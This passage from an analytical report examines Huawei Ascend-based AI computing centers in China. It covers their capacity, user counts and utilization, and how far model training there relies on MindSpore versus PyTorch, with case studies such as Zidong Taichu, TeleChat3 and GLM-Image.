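Wuhan's 400 petaflops equals the nominal peak of about 400 Nvidia H100s, a 2022 chip rated at 989 teraflops in FP16. Huawei now sells a single system, the Ascend 384 supernode, that reaches about 307 petaflops with the Ascend 910C. It links 384 of these chips closely enough for them to work as one computer. Each 910C combines two processors of the 910B class and provides about 800 teraflops. 董 and 白 (2026), in *华为发布新一代AI算力基础设施*, reported in September that more than 1,000 Ascend supernodes of various models were in commercial use.

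Public facilities have grown as well. Beijing has a separate public computing platform of 10,000 petaflops, 20 times the Ascend center's short-term target. Its first 3,500 petaflops came online in March 2024, according to Beijing Daily (2025), which does not name the chips. Shenzhen switched on an 11,000-petaflop cluster of Ascend 910Cs on March 26, 2026. Together with an earlier 3,000 petaflops, that makes 14,000, according to Global Times' *Shenzhen powers up new intelligent computing cluster* (2026).

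Reports describe the Shenzhen cluster as having more than 10,000 chips, and DIGITIMES Asia's *Shenzhen launches China's first full-stack domestic 14,000P AI cluster* gives roughly 14,000 for both phases. At 800 teraflops each, 14,000 chips would provide 11,200 petaflops, which is close to the 11,000 petaflops of the second phase alone. This also suggests that the capacity is measured in FP16, because the chip runs 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast and would reach 11,000 petaflops with only about 6,900 chips.

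The Shenzhen project also reports that 0.3 in every 1,000 devices fail per day. If that means chips, the first phase would lose about one a day, so a long training run across all of them would have to save its progress regularly. DIGITIMES Asia cautions that some technical details read more like engineering briefings than independently verified disclosures. Its report describes the software as Ascend and CANN (misspelled "CAAN") and does not mention MindSpore.

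Huawei's own data center in Inner Mongolia is far larger than any of these. *Huawei Horinger* (2026), by the research organization Epoch AI, estimates that it had the equivalent of 81,000 H100s in August 2026, up from 19,000 in June 2025, probably in 910B and 910C chips. Epoch AI works from satellite images, cooling equipment and company statements, so the figure is less certain than a chip count.

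| Facility | Peak in FP16 (petaflops) | Multiple of the Wuhan center |
|---|---|---|
| Wuhan AI Computing Center | 400 | 1 |
| Cloud Brain II | about 1,000 | 2.5 |
| Shenzhen cluster, both phases | 14,000 | 35 |
| Huawei Horinger | about 80,000 (estimate) | 200 |

Horinger also appears to be much cheaper for its capacity. Epoch AI estimates its capital cost at $6.4 billion, which is about $79,000 per H100-equivalent. Tianjin's budget of up to $185 million for 300 petaflops is about $610,000 per H100-equivalent, nearly eight times as much. The comparison is rough because Tianjin's budget is an upper limit that may cover more than computing equipment, and Horinger uses newer chips.

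## Who uses the city centers, and how far the work depends on MindSpore

The high cost of the city centers' capacity would be easier to justify if they had trained important models or served many users. Accounts of their work often conflate training a model at a center, hosting it there, and building it with MindSpore. Training can occupy thousands of chips for weeks, while hosting, which means running the finished model for users, may take only a few. Developers can use MindSpore on any Ascend machine, including a private one, so a model built with MindSpore was not necessarily trained or hosted at a city center.

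### Zidong Taichu

Zidong Taichu is the model most closely associated with Wuhan's AI center. The Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CASIA) developed it with Huawei and Wuhan AI Research, a local institute that CASIA leads. The first version, from July 2021, handled text, images and speech. Version 2.0 added video, 3D scans and sensor signals. *From Perception to Cognition*, an article on MindSpore's website, lists uses from sign language teaching to medical image interpretation.

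The article gives the first version "hundreds of billions" of parameters, which is probably a loose translation. A Chinese report on Huanqiu uses 千亿, the usual term for a model of around 100 billion parameters, and Hannas and colleagues cite a claimed 100 billion for version 3.0. In May 2023 the developers opened a version with only 3.8 billion parameters, which MindSpore describes as based on Ascend and MindSpore. Huanqiu reports that CASIA and its partner were building version 2.0 on Ascend and MindSpore too.

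The evidence on where the training took place is weaker. MindSpore's article credits the Wuhan center's computing power with supporting Zidong Taichu, but doesn't specify the version, the number of chips or the kind of support. Hannas and colleagues write only that the center "hosts" the model. The center opened two months before the first release. If CASIA had used all of the initial 100 petaflops for those two months at 40% MFU, it would have had

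10^17 × 0.40 × 5.18 × 10^6 ≈ 2.1 × 10^23 operations.

Training a model that uses all of its 100 billion parameters for every token takes 6 × 10^11 operations per token, so this much computing would cover about 345 billion tokens, or 3.5 per parameter. The center could have trained the first version, but only lightly and with no chips left for other customers. CASIA may have done some of the work elsewhere, or used a design that activates only part of the model at a time.

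CASIA did at least some related research on Nvidia hardware. *OPT* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) describes a CASIA model from the same month that handles the same three kinds of data. Wang Jinqiao, a leader of the Zidong Taichu project, co-wrote the paper. OPT learned partly by reconstructing text or images after the researchers hid one or two of the three inputs. It got 31% of words wrong in a speech recognition test, compared with 47 to 57% for three existing systems, but the test recordings came from the same collection as OPT's training data.

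The team trained OPT on four Nvidia V100 chips. OPT's central component is the size of BERT-base, a language model with about 110 million parameters, so OPT cannot be the 100-billion-parameter model. It was probably a prototype for Zidong Taichu. If so, CASIA had to move the method from Nvidia chips to Ascend.

### LuoJiaNet and a client in Beijing

LuoJiaNet, the other well-known project at the Wuhan center, is a software framework for analyzing satellite and aerial images, so it has no parameter count of its own. Wuhan University signed an agreement with Huawei in May 2021 and built LuoJiaNet with Huawei's MindSpore team. *LuoJiaNET*, a page by the international remote sensing society ISPRS, lists ready-made networks for five tasks, including classifying land use and detecting changes between images.

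Most software for this work cuts a large image into tiles, analyzes them one by one and joins the results. A network that processes only one tile at a time may misidentify a field or river at the tile's edge. LuoJiaNet instead divides the computation among chips, so the network can use information from the whole image.

LuoJiaNet depends heavily on MindSpore. Wuhan University's *LuoJia “Gemini” of WHU opens up to the world* (2022) credits a team of 12, working with Huawei, with 3.88 million lines of code in a year and a half. (Another passage in the article gives 38.8 million.) Even the lower figure is more than 200,000 lines per team member per year, so a large part of the code probably came from MindSpore itself. LuoJiaNet doesn't require Ascend chips, however, because it also runs on CPUs and GPUs. It can also convert models from the competing frameworks PyTorch and TensorFlow.

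Hannas and colleagues write that the Wuhan center hosts LuoJiaNet. The center also sponsored an August 2022 meeting of the project's industry alliance with Huawei and the university, according to MindSpore's *Building a Promising Future for Remote Sensing Applications*. Neither source describes a particular training run there.

A job in Beijing is better documented. The MindSpore project (2023) announced in August that the Beijing Ascend center had used MindSpore to train, fine-tune and run Baichuan, an open language model from a Chinese startup. A client from an unnamed industry then continued the model's pretraining on 160 of the center's chips. Those chips would total about 41 petaflops at the original Ascend 910's rating.

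| | Training at the center | Hosting at the center | Use of MindSpore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zidong Taichu | Possible; MindSpore credits the center's computing power | Yes, according to Hannas and colleagues | Yes for the 3.8-billion version and, according to Huanqiu, version 2.0 |
| LuoJiaNet | No specific run reported | Yes, according to Hannas and colleagues | Yes; Huawei's MindSpore team helped build it |
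| Baichuan in Beijing | Further training of an existing model | Yes | Yes, for the center's work on the model |

### What the user counts measure

The centers usually report their success as a number of users.

| Center | Date | Reported users | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wuhan | March 2023 | 270 users | Hannas and colleagues |
| Wuhan | September 2024 | 300 companies | Hannas and colleagues |
| Wuhan | November 2025 | More than 400 companies | CAICT |
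| Tianjin | March 2023 | 35 companies, 23 research institutes and universities | Li |
| Dalian | November 2025 | 55 companies, 174 research teams | CAICT |
| Hangzhou | November 2025 | More than 500 local companies and schools | CAICT |

Wuhan's three figures count different things, so they don't establish steady growth. The first counts "users", which may include universities, and the second counts companies served. The third, from CAICT, counts companies that have "moved in" (入驻), which doesn't necessarily mean they use the chips. For Tianjin, Li reports that 58 organizations had signed contracts by the time the center opened, so that figure shows expected demand.

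A user can also be very small. If Wuhan's 400 petaflops were divided equally among 400 companies, each would have one petaflops, or about four Ascend 910s, which is half a server. The Beijing client with 160 chips had about as much computing power as 40 such companies. In Dalian, the center's 229 main accounts equal the number of its companies and research teams combined, so a team that tries the service once counts as much as one that trains models for months.

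CAICT estimates that 90% of training cases are fine-tuning, but that pretraining takes 90 to 99% of the computing that goes into a large model. This helps explain how a center can have hundreds of customers and still have many idle chips.

The centers also count the "solutions" they have helped companies develop. Wuhan had 184 in July 2023, according to China Services Info, and more than 300 by November 2025, according to CAICT. Dalian reports more than 150 and Hangzhou more than 200. The sources don't define a solution or state how much computing one takes, but a rough calculation is possible. Suppose each solution requires fine-tuning a model with 10 billion parameters on 100 million tokens:

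6 × 10^10 × 10^8 = 6 × 10^18 operations.

At 40% MFU, the whole Wuhan center could do this in about 38 seconds, and all 300 solutions in just over three hours. Developers usually repeat a run many times, but even a hundred runs per solution would occupy the whole center for only 13 days. Running the finished products for customers could take far more computing, and the number of solutions doesn't measure that either.

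The service can still be valuable to a small company. A manager at Handleray, one of the Wuhan center's customers, said the company had spent less on computing, trained models faster and delivered products sooner.

### How full the centers are

Occupancy would be a better measure, but few centers publish it. CAICT singled out centers led by local state-owned companies as weak and described a habit of putting construction ahead of operation. It advises local governments to prevent low-quality duplication and a rush to build. It doesn't publish the load figures behind this judgment, so the number of underused centers is unclear.

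The individual rates in CAICT's report come from centers that it presents as successes. Ningbo's center has had a utilization rate above 80% since it opened in January 2023. It has just over 40 user organizations, about a tenth as many as Wuhan's. A center in Lichuan, a small city in Hubei, passed an 80% "fill rate" within three months of launching a service based on DeepSeek's models. CAICT doesn't name the chips at either center, so these rates can't be taken as evidence about Ascend.

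Shenzhen's new cluster does use Ascend chips. DIGITIMES Asia reports that its overall utilization is 92%, that customers had taken all of the first phase, and that nearly 50 organizations had signed up for the second. The 92% is almost certainly the share of capacity booked, since CAICT considers it good for model training to reach even 40 to 50% of the chips' peak compute (the MFU). If all 3,000 petaflops of the first phase were booked, an overall rate of 92% would mean customers had also booked about 90% of the second phase's 11,000. The 50 organizations would then average about 200 petaflops each, half the capacity of Wuhan's entire center.

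This suggests strong demand for large clusters of Huawei's newer chips, but not necessarily for the older and smaller city centers. Large customers also have other choices, since China had 42 clusters of at least 10,000 AI chips by the end of 2025, according to Global Times. The industry ministry's utilization rate is a national average, so it can't show how use of the city centers compares with use of these clusters.

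Operators can join the platforms that broker spare capacity, and they can also look for more work in inference, which means running finished models. In 2025 these were often DeepSeek models.

### DeepSeek and PyTorch on Ascend

DeepSeek is a Chinese company whose open reasoning model, R1, attracted worldwide attention in January 2025. CAICT reports that Chongqing's center adapted its Ascend hardware to run six R1-series models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. Hangzhou's center also offers "distilled" versions, which are smaller models trained on the output of a larger one.

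Most of the work on these models took place elsewhere. The documentation for MindIE-LLM, Huawei's software for running language models, lists versions such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. Qwen is Alibaba's model family and Llama is Meta's, so a center that serves these versions is running an Alibaba or Meta model that DeepSeek trained further. The 70-billion-parameter version needs only eight chips on one of Huawei's inference servers.

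The full DeepSeek model, with 671 billion parameters, is more demanding. When China Telecom's Guangdong branch ran it on an Ascend supernode cluster, engineers had to tune the software for the hardware. Output per chip rose to between 2.5 and 4.3 times its earlier level, depending on the task, according to CAICT. A center without such engineers may get much less output from the same chips.

Ascend users can avoid MindSpore in training as well. Huawei provides an adapter, torch_npu, that lets PyTorch programs run on Ascend chips by passing operations such as matrix multiplication to CANN. *Environment Installation* describes the setup for the InternEvo training framework. Users install torch_npu, but they can't install FlashAttention or Apex, two add-ons common on Nvidia systems. InternEvo's developers wrote their own replacements. Adapting an existing PyTorch program therefore takes some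 work, but usually much less than rewriting it for MindSpore.

Huawei's own developers also work with PyTorch. In June 2026 they removed references to MindSpore from the documentation of *MindSpeed-MM*, Huawei Ascend's toolkit for training models on text, images and video, according to its change log. Other recent changes concern FSDP2, PyTorch's method of splitting a model among chips, and models such as Alibaba's Qwen3.5. This evidence is limited because it covers only one toolkit, and a change to the documentation does not prove that the code dropped MindSpore.

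### Large models trained with MindSpore

The strongest recent evidence for MindSpore comes from China Telecom. The company trained an earlier version of its TeleChat language model on 640 Nvidia A100s. For TeleChat2, it moved to its own cloud center in Shanghai and used MindSpore on clusters of up to about 8,000 Ascend chips. *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) gives the MFU for the version with 115 billion parameters, which the reports on PanGu-α and Zidong Taichu do not:

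| Chips | Stages in the pipeline | Groups of layers per stage | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 8 | 1 | 36.3% |
| 4,096 | 8 | 2 | 33.8% |
| 6,144 | 8 | 3 | 34.1% |

These results fall short of CAICT's 40 to 50% benchmark, but they barely decline as the cluster grows. The third column helps explain why. In a pipeline, each chip must wait for the chips before it. With *p* stages, *m* small batches of data and *v* groups of layers per stage, the idle share of the time is roughly

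(*p* − 1) ÷ (*v* × *m* + *p* − 1).

On 4,096 chips, each copy of the model processed eight training sequences per step. If each sequence was one small batch, a simple pipeline would have been idle for 7 ÷ 15, or 47%, of the time. Giving each stage two separate groups of layers lets later chips start sooner and cuts the idle time to 30%. Using three groups, as on 6,144 chips, cuts it to 23%. The extra groups require more communication between chips.

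MindSpore did not cover all of TeleChat's training. For reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards correct answers, the team used OpenRLHF, a toolkit built on PyTorch.

*Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes TeleChat3 models with 105 billion, 438 billion and 1.12 trillion parameters, all trained with MindSpore. The largest was trained on 8,192 Ascend devices. KrASIA's *China Telecom trains AI models on Huawei chips* identifies the chips as 910Bs and notes that the models trail leading American ones on key benchmarks.

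The project also automated a task that the PanGu-α team did by hand in 2021, choosing how to divide a model among chips. A new tool searches for the best division, which cut the work for the 438-billion-parameter version from about seven days to half a day. On 4,096 chips, a training step took 39.97 seconds with the tool's plan and 40.08 with the better of two plans by experts, so almost all of the benefit was in engineers' time.

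Other problems required close cooperation with Huawei. The model's many short operations triggered the chips' power-saving mode, which slowed the chips down as if they were idle. Changing the firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip, raised training speed by 25 to 30%. Before another large run, the team found that results on two hardware platforms diverged because a framework inconsistently applied weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters from growing too large. Seventeen of the report's 54 authors work at Huawei. A small company renting a few servers from a city center could hardly expect that much help from Huawei.

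Liu, Wang and colleagues don't say where TeleChat3 was trained. CAICT links China Telecom's trillion-parameter models to the company's cluster in Lingang, Shanghai, so TeleChat3 probably trained there. TeleChat3 is therefore evidence that MindSpore is used for training on Ascend, but not that the city centers are used for it.

A center the size of Wuhan's may still have enough capacity for the smallest version. The MindSpore project (2026) announced it as TeleChat3-105B-A4.7-Thinking, a name indicating that only 4.7 billion parameters are active for each token. Training it on a trillion tokens takes about 2.8 × 10^22 operations. At TeleChat2's 34% MFU, 400 petaflops of computing capacity could complete this training in 2.4 days, or train the model on 15 trillion tokens in about 36 days. The chips would have to form a single cluster, with one customer reserving all of them.

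GLM-Image, an image generator that the Chinese AI company Zhipu released in January 2026, is another recent example. MindSpore's *智谱联合昇腾+昇思，开源首个自主创新算力底座训练的多模态SOTA模型* (2026) describes it as trained entirely on Chinese computing technology. The first part of the model lays out the image as a sequence of tokens, and the second, a diffusion decoder, turns them into a detailed picture. The article explicitly links only the first part to Ascend servers and MindSpore, but it also mentions an Ascend feature that stabilizes diffusion training, so the decoder may have been trained on the same system.

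MindSpore's developers report that preparing operations in parallel on the CPUs made training 20% faster, and that overlapping communication with computation added 10%. These gains are over their own earlier setup, so they don't show how MindSpore compares with PyTorch. The article doesn't name a training site. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, did not disclose how many chips it used or how much computing the training took, according to *Refining Words in Pictures*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI.
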